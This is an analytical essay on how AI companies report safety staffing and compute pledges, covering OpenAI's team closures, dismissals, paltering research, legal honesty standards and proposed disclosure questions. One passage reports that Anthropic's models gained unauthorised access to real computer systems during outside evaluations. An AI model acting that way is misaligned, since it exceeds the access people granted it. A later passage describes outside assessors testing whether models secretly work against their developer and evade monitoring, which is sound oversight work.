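Mission Alignment, the OpenAI team that was due to inherit some of AGI Readiness's projects, lasted less than a year and a half. Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. By February 2026, OpenAI had disbanded the team and transferred its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". By August, he had left OpenAI, as had the safety leader Johannes Heidecke and the ethics chief Chloé Bakalar, according to a Financial Times report recounted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

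Whether safety lost seven people when OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in February depends on the team's purpose. Data Phoenix said the team helped explain OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, and kept the company's internal operations consistent with it. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quoted OpenAI's own description of the team's work as ensuring that AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". If the team mainly did communications, its closure hardly changes the number of safety staff. If OpenAI's description was accurate, the company closed a safety team without saying who would take over its work.

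In August 2026 the Financial Times and OpenAI disagreed about whether a team still existed. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, at the end of July. A spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times, which didn't withdraw its report, had likewise said that senior staff in existing teams were taking over subjects such as biology and cyber.

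Chalmers would suggest banning the word "disbanded", and without it little of this dispute is left. Both sides describe specialists who each handle one kind of risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. So the change may have caused no departures, and the number of people assessing catastrophic risks may be the same as before. OpenAI hasn't published how many people do this work, or whether anyone below Jain still combines their findings.

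A team can also keep its name while its leaders change. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, who had set up Preparedness, to another research role in 2024. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and he led the team for about five months before moving to the narrower subject of AI systems that improve themselves. A count of teams would have shown no change in 2024, and a count of departures from the company would have missed both moves.

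### Anthropic's 150 engineers

A company can also temporarily move staff to safety work without hiring anyone. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented this as still under way, but Anthropic said the effort began in early April and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer.

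If all 150 engineers worked on this full-time for three months, they count as 37.5 full-time equivalents over a year. Anthropic didn't say how long each engineer stayed, how many stayed for good, or how the 150 were divided among the three subjects. That division matters because much reliability work is keeping a service running, which customers want anyway. But the figure leaves out the researchers who moved from model training to security and safeguards, and Anthropic didn't say how many there were.

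The figure of 150 also doesn't show whether people worked on the right problem. Anthropic acknowledged that the effort had overlooked evaluations, the tests that companies run on their models, and especially those run by outside organisations. It published the post because its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such evaluations, in an outside company's environment.

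### Three dismissals and a resignation

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in the week before 5 October 2026. Around the same time, David Robinson, its safety transparency lead, resigned after more than three years. He published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that the company deals with safety problems only after they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

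OpenAI said it had fired the three for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). It later said they had broken policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. A research leader wrote in a memo to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

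The three gave a different account on X, quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property and called the firings "pretextual". Korbak wrote that the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. He added that OpenAI put nothing in writing. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

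Parts of the two accounts are compatible. "Sensitive information" covers more than intellectual property, so Balesni could have broken a policy without sharing intellectual property. Wang doesn't deny that she had access to the inbox, and she and OpenAI may only disagree about whether using it was an offence. A company can also enforce a genuine rule against people it already wants to get rid of. But the three insist that their safety work or their outspokenness was the reason, and OpenAI denies it, so one side is wrong about that.

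The rules, the records of what each person did, and the treatment of other employees who did similar things would show who is right. Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the legal think tank LawAI, wrote on X that California whistleblower law generally doesn't protect disclosures to private third parties. That affects whether the dismissals were lawful but doesn't explain why OpenAI made them.

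The number of departures, four, means little unless readers also know how many safety staff OpenAI has, how many usually leave, and whether the company replaces them. A headcount also doesn't reflect experience, so it would be unchanged if OpenAI replaced all four with new graduates. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside review by METR and the research group Redwood.

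### Whether a reorganised team survives

When a company says that a team continues in another form, it helps to ask whether the team's people, mandate, budget and authority to delay a release have carried over. "Mandate" means the problem someone is assigned to solve, and "budget" includes compute. The table applies this test to the five teams, using public information from the companies, staff and journalists.

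| Team | People | Mandate | Budget | Authority to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft ethics and society | Most transferred, last few laid off | Product teams, according to Montgomery | Not public | None apparent before the closure |
| Superalignment | Some left, some moved to similar work | Spread across OpenAI's research | Far below the pledge before the closure, by Kahn's sources' account | None reported |
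| AGI Readiness | About half left, by Campbell's account | Divided among several teams | Not public | It advised the company |
| Mission Alignment | All seven transferred | No successor named | Not public | None reported |
| Preparedness | No job losses reported | Continues by subject, according to OpenAI | Not public | OpenAI hasn't said who has it |

The people are the least important of the four. A team can replace every member over several years and remain the same team, as long as somebody still has the job and the means to do it. If a company moves all of a team's members to other projects and assigns nobody their old problem, it has closed the team, even if it still employs all of them. This may have happened to Mission Alignment.

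A team can also lose most of its resources before it is formally closed. If the Superalignment team never received its promised budget, closing it took away fewer resources than the 2023 announcement would suggest.

A team's authority is the hardest thing to assess from outside, and some teams never had any. Microsoft's ethics and society team wrote a memo warning that the company's new image generator could copy living artists' styles, and suggested blocking their names as prompts. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft released the tool in test countries without adopting this proposal or another in the memo. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the concerns. On either account, the team could apparently recommend changes but couldn't delay the launch until Microsoft made them. A successor team with the same powers would pass the test on authority even though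 it couldn't stop a launch.

Authority matters most for the Preparedness team, because its assessments could lead OpenAI to hold back a model. Weeks after the team's reported break-up, OpenAI announced early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. It slowed the model's development in response. So the rules were still in use, and someone at OpenAI could still apply them. The company hasn't said whether that person had been on the Preparedness team.

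## When a literally true statement misleads

In the earlier example, a company closes its long-term safety team in the same year that its safety staff grows by a fifth, and an executive truthfully announces the growth. Many listeners will conclude that work on long-term safety grew, when it shrank. The all, none or some test doesn't catch this, because it checks what a claim can mean, and the executive made no claim about long-term safety.

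### What listeners add to the words

In lectures at Harvard in 1967, the philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners work out what a speaker means from what she says. He argued that people in a conversation assume the others are cooperating, so they expect a speaker to give as much information as they need, to say only what she has evidence for, to keep to the point and to be clear. When her words alone don't meet these expectations, they look for an unstated thought that would make sense of them, which Grice called an implicature.

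In Paul Grice's best-known example, a tutor writes a reference for a pupil who wants a philosophy job. The tutor says only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. The reader assumes that the tutor would have praised the pupil's philosophy if he could, and concludes that the pupil is no good at it.

A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself. The tutor could add that the pupil is the best philosopher he has taught, but he couldn't add that the pupil's English is poor. In the summary of its 2023 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was starting a new team and dedicating 20% of its secured compute "to this effort". It could have added that other teams would get most of that compute, or that most of it would arrive in 2026. Either addition would have surprised readers without contradicting the sentence, but adding that the true figure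 was 5% would have contradicted it. So OpenAI stated the 20% figure, while the idea that the new team would get a large share early was an inference by readers.

### Paltering

Paltering is using true statements to give someone a false belief. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from outright lying, which requires a false statement, and from lying by omission, in which the speaker stays silent while someone else makes a mistake. For example, a manager who expects no sales growth next year is paltering if a negotiator asks him about next year and he truthfully replies that his company's sales have grown consistently for ten years.

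The researchers asked 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School how often they did each of these things. About half (52%) said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21% said they told outright lies that often. Nearly a third thought they were being honest when they paltered.

These percentages call for some caution because the executives were reporting their own behaviour and one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On this paper's page at Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, where her colleagues record who collected the data, three of the four said she was involved in collecting the data for this survey but not for the other studies, and the fourth didn't know. The page contains no finding against the survey, and Rogers has posted its data.

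In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. When a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems, some sellers could either admit the faults or lie, while the others could either admit them or reply, truthfully, that the car had started without trouble the week before in freezing weather. The lie gave sellers an 80% chance of a $1 bonus, the misleading truth 60%, and honesty 30%. Although lying paid best, only 55% of the sellers who could lie did so, compared with 71% of those who could mislead with the true statement.

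In another experiment, 80 students played the owners of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with research assistants who played the buyers. The land was worth much more for commercial development, which the buyers secretly planned. When the owners asked about this, some buyers told the truth and some lied. Others said, truthfully, that they had only ever developed residential property.

| Buyer's answer | Owners who thought the plan was commercial | Average price owners would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated by owners who had learned the plan (1–7) |
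|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Misleading truth | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The differences between the bottom two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Paltering fooled the owners about as well as lying did, and it damaged the buyers' reputations about as much when the owners found out.

People who palter judge it more kindly than the people they mislead do. In an online version of the land sale, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while sellers rated the buyers' honesty at 2.8. People also judge themselves more harshly for misleading someone who asked a direct question. In an experiment with 255 people, those who imagined giving a misleading answer to a direct question rated their own ethics at 2.7 out of 7, compared with 3.4 for those who imagined volunteering the same statement.

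This may be one reason disputes over safety pledges become so bitter. An executive who has checked every word of a statement may feel that critics are slandering him, while the critics feel he lied to them. But the experiments are a poor guide to how often companies mislead the public with true statements, because they involved strangers, small sums and one-off bargains, and the researchers chose the misleading words.

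### Three legal standards

American law treats true but misleading statements differently depending on the setting. The three examples below illustrate possible standards of honesty. They don't show that any AI company broke the law.

The U.S. Supreme Court set the most lenient of these standards in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was testifying under oath at a bankruptcy hearing about his company's assets. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any. Bronston replied that the company had once had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was also true, but he had had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury, and the Court unanimously overturned the conviction. It held that a literally true answer isn't perjury even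 if the witness intends it to mislead, and that a lawyer should notice when an answer doesn't fit the question and ask again.

The justices recognized what the answer implied, explaining in a footnote that a questioner may assume a witness wouldn't mention the company's account unless he meant to deny having one of his own. They also limited their decision, noting that fraud law is stricter because a person committing fraud generally chooses and arranges the facts himself, whereas lawyers largely control what a witness discusses. And they doubted that someone who had entered a shop 50 times would be even technically truthful if he answered "five" when asked how often.

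The Federal Trade Commission judges an advertisement by its overall impression. Under its policy statement to Congress (FTC, 1983), an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would probably affect their choices. If it has several reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Accurate small print doesn't always make up for a misleading headline. If an advertisement targets a particular group, such as doctors, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. But sellers aren't responsible for every silly mistake, such as believing that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The commission restated the test in the Federal Register (2016), where it called the overall impression the "net impression".

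In one of the FTC's older cases, a television advertisement for a shaving product appeared to show it working on sandpaper, but the advertisers had used plexiglass without telling viewers. The Supreme Court upheld the FTC's decision that this was deceptive, according to *Deceptive and Unfair Practices*, a chapter in a handbook on consumer law.

Securities law distinguishes half-truths from silence. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) involved a company whose subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule limiting ships' fuel to 0.5% sulphur by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its shares fell 41%. Moab sued,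 arguing that Macquarie had a duty to disclose the rule's likely effects.

The Court unanimously held that silence alone can't support such a lawsuit under the anti-fraud rule Moab relied on, even when another regulation requires disclosure. An investor has to identify a statement that the missing information made misleading. The justices described half-truths as statements that tell the truth "only so far as it goes" and leave out critical information. They sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether Macquarie had told any half-truths.

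In a hypothetical case, a company has promised its safety team 20% of its chips and delivered 1%. Asked whether the team has had its 20%, the chief executive replies, truthfully, that the company has never spent more on safety. Under oath, that answer wouldn't be perjury. In an advertisement aimed at customers who care about safety, it could well be deceptive, because many of them would reasonably conclude that the promise was on track. In a statement to investors, it could be a half-truth if the shortfall mattered to them. Under the rule in Macquarie, investors couldn't sue if she had said nothing to them at all.

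A public announcement by an AI company is more like the advertisement than the testimony, because the company chooses the facts and the wording, and readers can't cross-examine the company. The FTC's standard is therefore the fairest of the three for judging whether OpenAI's announcement was honest.

### The charge against OpenAI

One can accuse OpenAI of misleading people about its pledge without showing that it said anything false. The accusation has four premises:

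1. The audience took the pledge to mean a large, early share of compute for the new team.
2. OpenAI knew this.
3. OpenAI gained from the belief.
4. OpenAI didn't correct it.

For the statement to have been misleading, the belief must also have been wrong. People told Fortune that the team never got the compute, which is good evidence that the belief was wrong.

Many readers do seem to have thought the compute was for the team, as Stein-Perlman recalled. In the New Yorker passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Farrow and Marantz still described the announcement in 2026 as a pledge that "the team would get" the 20%. The announcement was also partly a job advertisement, since its summary ends by inviting machine-learning researchers and engineers to apply. Someone deciding whether to join would want to know how many chips she could use, and would reasonably expect a good number of them while she was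 there.

But nobody surveyed readers in 2023, and some were more careful, including the listeners who prompted Wiblin to ask whether the 20% might end up small. The evidence that people expected the compute early is the weakest, because it comes mostly from the word "dedicating".

By July 2024 OpenAI knew of at least one misunderstanding, because five senators had asked it in writing about 20% of "its computing resources". It also knew that Jan Leike, the head of the team, felt the team was getting less compute than it was due. According to the New Yorker passage, he complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

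Murati's reported answer is the most damaging evidence in the dispute because it suggests OpenAI made a promise that one of its most senior executives didn't believe in. But "never been realistic" could describe what she thought in July 2023 or what she concluded later, after seeing how many chips other projects needed. Only the first would mean she knew the announcement would raise false hopes. The words are also the magazine's paraphrase, and the passage doesn't give the conversation's date or the source of the account.

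Her answer is hard to reconcile with Kwon's statement to the senators that OpenAI was upholding the commitment. Both could be right if she meant 20% for Leike's team and he meant 20% for safety across the company. Otherwise, one of them was wrong about whether OpenAI could keep its promise.

**What OpenAI gained.** "It was a pretty effective retention tool," Leike told the magazine on the record. He had led the team, so he was in a good position to know why its members stayed. Readers may discount the remark a little because he left OpenAI for Anthropic, a competitor, but he also co-wrote the announcement, so the remark doesn't flatter him. It is better evidence of the pledge's effect than of its purpose, since a sincere promise can also persuade people to stay. It is unclear whether "it" meant the 20%, the new team or the whole announcement.

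OpenAI had used its principles to attract staff before. The New Yorker reported that Altman told early recruits OpenAI would remain a pure non-profit, and that programmers took significant pay cuts to work there. A company that recruits this way has a lot to gain from a large safety pledge.

OpenAI corrected part of the belief early, when Leike told Wiblin that the compute wasn't necessarily for his team. But many people who read the announcement would never have heard the interview, so the FTC's point about headlines and small print applies here too.

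OpenAI's reply to the senators is harder to defend. Kwon corrected the belief that the compute was for one team, and that correction made the pledge easier to keep. But he didn't say explicitly that the pledge was a share of only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which would have made the pledge look much smaller. A careful reader could work this out from the words "we had secured". Stein-Perlman called Kwon's sentence "close to the maximally misleading way" to say that the pledge covered only that compute and that OpenAI didn't have to use it for safety until 2027.

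The senators had asked a direct question, and people in the experiment by Rogers and colleagues judged paltering more harshly when it was a response to one. Kwon avoided giving the senators a percentage by answering that OpenAI was keeping the pledge. If his answer was literally true, it may still have been a half-truth, because it left out how little compute the team had reportedly received.

### The defence

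The line about many teams in OpenAI's announcement is a good answer to people who say the company promised the new team 20%. It is a weaker answer to someone who expected the team to get a large part of the compute and learned that it got 1–2% of the company's compute.

Research budgets also have to change with events. OpenAI warned in the announcement that research priorities would "evolve substantially". Within ten months, it had gone through a leadership fight and lost both heads of the team. Leike himself had said that nothing was ready to run at scale, and giving researchers thousands of chips they can't yet use doesn't help anyone. A sincere promise isn't misleading just because the company later changes its plans.

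However, this defence doesn't fit what OpenAI told the senators. If its plans had changed, Kwon could have explained why, but he wrote that the company continued to uphold its commitment. OpenAI can't easily argue both that it kept the pledge and that circumstances forced it to give the pledge up.

OpenAI also has until July 2027 to keep the pledge. The deadline matters more for whether it broke its promise than for whether it misled people, which depends on what they believed in 2023 and 2024 and what the company knew at the time. A researcher who took a job in 2023 because she expected plenty of compute doesn't benefit if it arrives after she has left.

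Finally, much of the evidence is anonymous or secondhand. The magazine's sources for the 1–2% figure are unnamed, as are Kahn's, and the public has seen no internal document in which anyone at OpenAI planned to mislead. This is a serious weakness for the 2023 announcement, because the only evidence that an executive doubted the pledge from the start is one ambiguous remark. It matters much less for the 2024 reply, because the senators' question and OpenAI's answer are both public and show that the company left a misunderstanding in place when it could have corrected it in a sentence.

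### Critics and the same standard

Critics can mislead in the same way. Writing that OpenAI promised safety "20% of its compute" leads readers to expect a share that grows with the company, which in the earlier example came to ten times a fixed reservation. A critic who knows the full wording but omits "secured to date" to make OpenAI look worse is doing what critics accuse the company of. Critics who copied the shorter wording from Leike's or Altman's posts have a better excuse.

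Some critics also claim more than the evidence supports. Mowshowitz titles this part of his newsletter "Superalignment Was Always Fake". Murati's answer and the shortfall are consistent with that claim, but they don't show that the effort was fake from the start. The team did real research and published some of it, and a company can neglect a promise that it once meant to keep.

Statements about closed teams carry a similar risk. "OpenAI disbanded its safety team" may be accurate about one team, but many readers will infer that the work stopped. When Platformer reported the end of Mission Alignment, it avoided this by naming the team and saying in the same sentence that its staff had moved to other teams. Holmes likewise told readers where the Superalignment researchers had gone before mentioning critics who thought the company wasn't serious about safety. Those critics may be right, and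 readers who know about the transfers can judge for themselves.

Critics usually know less than the company about who is doing what, so many of their misleading statements will be honest mistakes. Critics no longer have that excuse once the company has said publicly where the staff and their work have gone.

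## Questions that would settle the disputes

In July 2024, five senators wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI planned to honour "its previous public commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources" to AI safety research. They did not ask for the figures that would have settled the dispute over this pledge. OpenAI could truthfully answer yes without revealing how much compute any safety researcher had received.

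### Why the senators' question failed

The wording was part of the problem, because the senators asked about AI safety research in general and didn't specify what total the compute should be measured against or over what period. They also asked only what OpenAI planned to do, so it could truthfully say it planned to keep its promise even if it had delivered nothing.

The follow-up questions in the U.S. Senate letter made this worse. The senators asked for a percentage only if OpenAI answered no, and for a description of the steps it was taking if it answered yes. The percentage mattered most after a yes, because a company that said no would already have admitted the main point. At the end of the letter, the senators requested documentation on how OpenAI would meet a different set of promises, its voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, but they requested no documents about the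 20%.

Kwon's reply amounted to a yes, but neither it nor Altman's post the next day included a figure for compute delivered. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* then reported that Altman had reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% of the company's "computing resources", almost exactly the senators' phrase. So the exchange left the public with a looser version of the promise and no new information about whether OpenAI was keeping it.

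The senators could have asked this instead:

> From 5 July 2023 to 4 July 2024, how much compute did OpenAI use, across all its teams, for research on aligning superintelligence? Was it at least 20% of what the capacity secured by 5 July 2023 could do in a year? Please give both amounts in FLOP, at the chips' rated speed, and say whether the capacity includes chips on order.

A yes would have meant that OpenAI was keeping its pledge even if the pledge was a fixed reservation, regardless of how much compute the Superalignment team received. A no wouldn't have proved a breach, because OpenAI could still have been planning to deliver later, but the two amounts would have shown how much compute it still had to provide. An answer of 17% would have been close enough to count as a yes, since even Meta's fully loaded clusters ran only about 85% of the time.

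### Six questions about compute

That question covers one year of one pledge. Someone with more time, or with legal powers, could ask OpenAI for everything a complete claim about compute has to contain:

1. How much compute had OpenAI secured on 5 July 2023, in GPU-hours a year for each type of chip? Owned, rented and ordered capacity should be separate, with delivery dates for the orders.
2. How many GPU-hours has each team used for superintelligence alignment in each quarter since then, by type of chip?
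3. Which purposes does OpenAI count towards the pledge, and how much compute went to each? Work that also makes models more capable should have its own line.
4. How much compute did OpenAI reserve for this work each quarter, and how much could researchers get only on request?
5. How many GPU-hours did the researchers request beyond their budget, how many did managers grant and refuse, and for what reasons? How did other research teams fare?
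6. What schedule did OpenAI have for delivering the 20%, and when did someone write it?

| Subject | Disagreement | Answer that favours OpenAI | Answer that favours its critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | How much OpenAI promised | It had little on order, so it owed less | Orders made up much of the base, so the shortfall is larger |
| Quarterly use | Whether other teams made up for what the Superalignment team didn't get | Other teams used many times as much as that team | The total for all teams was hardly higher than that team's |
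| Purposes | Whether routine safety work fills the quota | Alignment research reaches the promised amount by itself | Only filters, monitoring and similar work bring it there |
| Reserved or on request | Whether OpenAI set the compute aside | It reserved the full amount, and researchers left some idle | Researchers needed permission for most of it |
| Requests | Whether managers starved the team | They treated other research teams much the same | They refused this team far more often and gave the chips to products |
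| Schedule | Whether OpenAI always meant to deliver late | A schedule from 2023 puts most of the compute in the last year | There is no schedule, or someone wrote it after Kahn's article |

The answers needn't all favour the same side. Other teams might have made up the whole shortfall while managers unfairly refused the Superalignment team's requests. In that case, Kahn's sources would be right about how OpenAI treated the team, and OpenAI would be right about the pledge.

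The figures for requests have to be in GPU-hours, because a count of requests can hide the refusal of a large one. Suppose a team makes nine requests for 10,000 GPU-hours each and one for 810,000, and managers refuse only the largest. The managers can truthfully say they granted 90% of the team's requests, though the team got 10% of the GPU-hours it asked for.

OpenAI may not have all of these records. Scheduling software tracks who ran a job and on which chips, but not necessarily why. Someone might have to go back through three years of projects and sort them by purpose. An outsider could then check a random sample.

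### The smallest set for the 2023 pledge

Three of the six answers would be enough to decide whether OpenAI is keeping its pledge: the base, the quarterly use for superintelligence alignment, and the schedule with its date. The records of requests and refusals would help explain a shortfall but aren't needed to find one.

Suppose the invented company, whose compute triples every year from 100 units, has used 15 units purely for alignment research by the end of its third year, and another 10 for work that also improves its products. A fixed reservation would have required 60 units by then, so the company is far behind whether or not the 10 count. The slow drip would have required 15, so it is on track either way. If the company promised the same total as the fixed reservation but planned to deliver late, it still owes between 55 and 65 units, or 2.0–2.4% of its compute in the fourth year,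 and only its schedule can show whether it planned to provide them.

If OpenAI used less compute than it promised, it should get the chance to show how much it reserved. "Dedicating" compute most naturally means reserving it, so if the company set aside the full amount and researchers left part of it idle, it kept its word. The accounts from Kahn's sources make this unlikely for the first year, but they don't cover the period after the team closed.

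After the four years end in July 2027, the base and the amounts reserved and used will be enough to show whether OpenAI kept its commitment. The schedule will still matter for judging whether Kwon told the senators the truth in 2024.

### Four questions about staff

A company's staff figures should work like a bank statement, with an opening balance, a closing balance and every change in between. For any two dates, an outsider could ask:

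1. How many full-time equivalents did each kind of safety work have on each date, under the same definitions?
2. How many people doing each kind of work joined the company, and how many left it?
3. How many transferred into or out of each kind of work, and where did they come from or go?
4. How many kept the same job but moved into or out of a safety category because the company changed its definitions?

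Because the answers have to add up, it is harder to leave something out. The table uses the earlier example of an invented company that closed its long-term safety team. In this example, everyone works full-time and all 16 remaining members of that team move to product safety. The company also relabels 20 engineers, who keep its service running, as safety staff.

| | Long-term safety | Product safety | Total |
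|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| Joined the company | 0 | +40 | +40 |
| Left the company | −14 | 0 | −14 |
| Transferred | −16 | +16 | 0 |
| Relabelled | 0 | +20 | +20 |
| End of year | 0 | 176 | 176 |

The middle rows show that 20 of the 46 extra people do the same work as before and that nobody is left on long-term safety. Without those rows, the company could simply announce that its safety staff had grown by 35%. If some people work part-time, the statement also needs a row for changes in hours.

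Counting staff by the kind of work they do would settle most of the argument over OpenAI's Preparedness team. If OpenAI had as many full-time-equivalent staff assessing catastrophic risks at the end of August 2026 as at the end of June, it was right that the work continued. A sharp fall in that number would support the Financial Times's report that the company had broken up the team.

The numbers of people who joined and left matter most for Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16. If the company hired almost nobody for this work in the same months, he was right about the size of the loss. If it hired ten people, he was still right about the departures, but OpenAI could fairly say it had replaced most of those who left.

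Asking about transfers would show what became of Mission Alignment's seven members. OpenAI would look better if several of them still spent most of their time on the team's old problems, and its critics would be right if all seven now did something else. Asking about labels would help test Microsoft's claim that it increased its responsible-AI staff over six years. The claim would deserve credit if most of the increase came from new hires or people who changed jobs, but very little if it came from adding a line about responsible AI to existing job descriptions.

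### What Australia learned about X

A regulator has already forced a technology company to give staff figures of this kind. On 21 June 2023, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, sent a legal notice to X Corp., the owner of Twitter (now X), requiring it to report what it was doing about online hate. The company had to give its staff numbers for the day before Elon Musk took over Twitter in October 2022 and for 31 May 2023. eSafety published the answers in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024).

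| Staff | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety engineers, worldwide | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| All trust and safety staff, worldwide | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety staff, Asia-Pacific | 111 | 61 | −45% |
| Trust and safety staff, Australia | 1 | 0 | −100% |
| Staff dedicated to hateful conduct, worldwide | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Content moderators employed by X, worldwide | 107 | 51 | −52% |
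| Content moderators on contract, worldwide | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff, worldwide | 68 | 15 | −78% |

Commissioner Julie Inman Grant, a former Twitter employee, said nobody had made these figures public before, according to the South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk's X tells watchdog it has shed 1,000 'safety' staff*.

X said it reported zero full-time staff working only on hateful conduct because a broader team covered it along with other kinds of toxic content. AI companies make the same defence when they spread safety staff across teams. X also reported zero for the day before Musk's takeover, so these figures are not evidence of a cut under him.

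eSafety decided that X hadn't complied with the notice. X later sent more information to fill the gaps, but only after the deadline. The regulator took this into account and issued a formal notification that X had failed to comply. Even so, the public ended up with figures for ten categories of staff on two dates, which is far more than OpenAI, Microsoft or Anthropic has published about its safety staff.

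The size of a cut also depends heavily on which staff are counted. X had cut the moderators it employed by 52%, but most of its moderators were contractors. Counting both groups, the total fell from 2,720 to 2,356, or 13%. A critic could truthfully cite the 52% cut, and X could truthfully say it had kept 87% of all its moderators.

The regulator also needed to define each category so that the regional and worldwide figures would cover the same kinds of staff. X reported 111 trust and safety staff in the Asia-Pacific region, including contractors, but more than 2,000 content moderators there. The regional staff figure must therefore exclude most of the moderators, whereas the worldwide figure of 4,062 is large enough to include them. If it does, the regional and worldwide percentages describe different kinds of staff.

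Summaries of the answers were less precise than the answers themselves. eSafety's press release, *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, rounded the 30% fall up to "a third". The South China Morning Post reported that 1,213 trust and safety staff had left X. That number is the difference between the two staff totals, so more than 1,213 people must have left if X hired anyone for this work after the takeover. eSafety had asked for the two totals but not for the number of hires and departures between them.

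### Who could check the answers

A company can fill in every line of such a list and still get it wrong, so someone outside has to see the records. At OpenAI, the obvious candidates are four organisations named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), whose staff are to examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. They will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitoring too. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.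 Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these assignments covers how much compute or how many staff OpenAI gives to safety. Zvi Mowshowitz also objected that none of the four will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators goes further, because it covers metrics such as the share of research compute that the company gives to safety.

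According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, one of the agreements lets Transluce request more access during the six weeks. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce says it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Transluce could ask how much compute and staff time went into the tests it is reviewing. If OpenAI refused, readers would still learn that Transluce had asked.

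Publishing an answer would be harder, because OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report, presumably including compute figures. Transluce can then say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the full version will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. OpenAI is covering the cost of compute but isn't otherwise paying Transluce for the work.

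Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Kahn's sources told him that managers kept refusing requests for GPUs. If a researcher told Apollo the same thing, Apollo would need the records or OpenAI's confirmation to publish it.

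Outsiders may also have to wait for results. In September, OpenAI published seven principles for assessors, including time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. That reason doesn't apply to a figure for last year's compute, which contains nothing to fix.

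### The dispute over employee-like access

The agreements started a new argument about a loosely worded promise. In September 2026, after Anthropic said it would let independent evaluators work inside the company, Altman promised OpenAI's evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the November programme fell far short of that promise.

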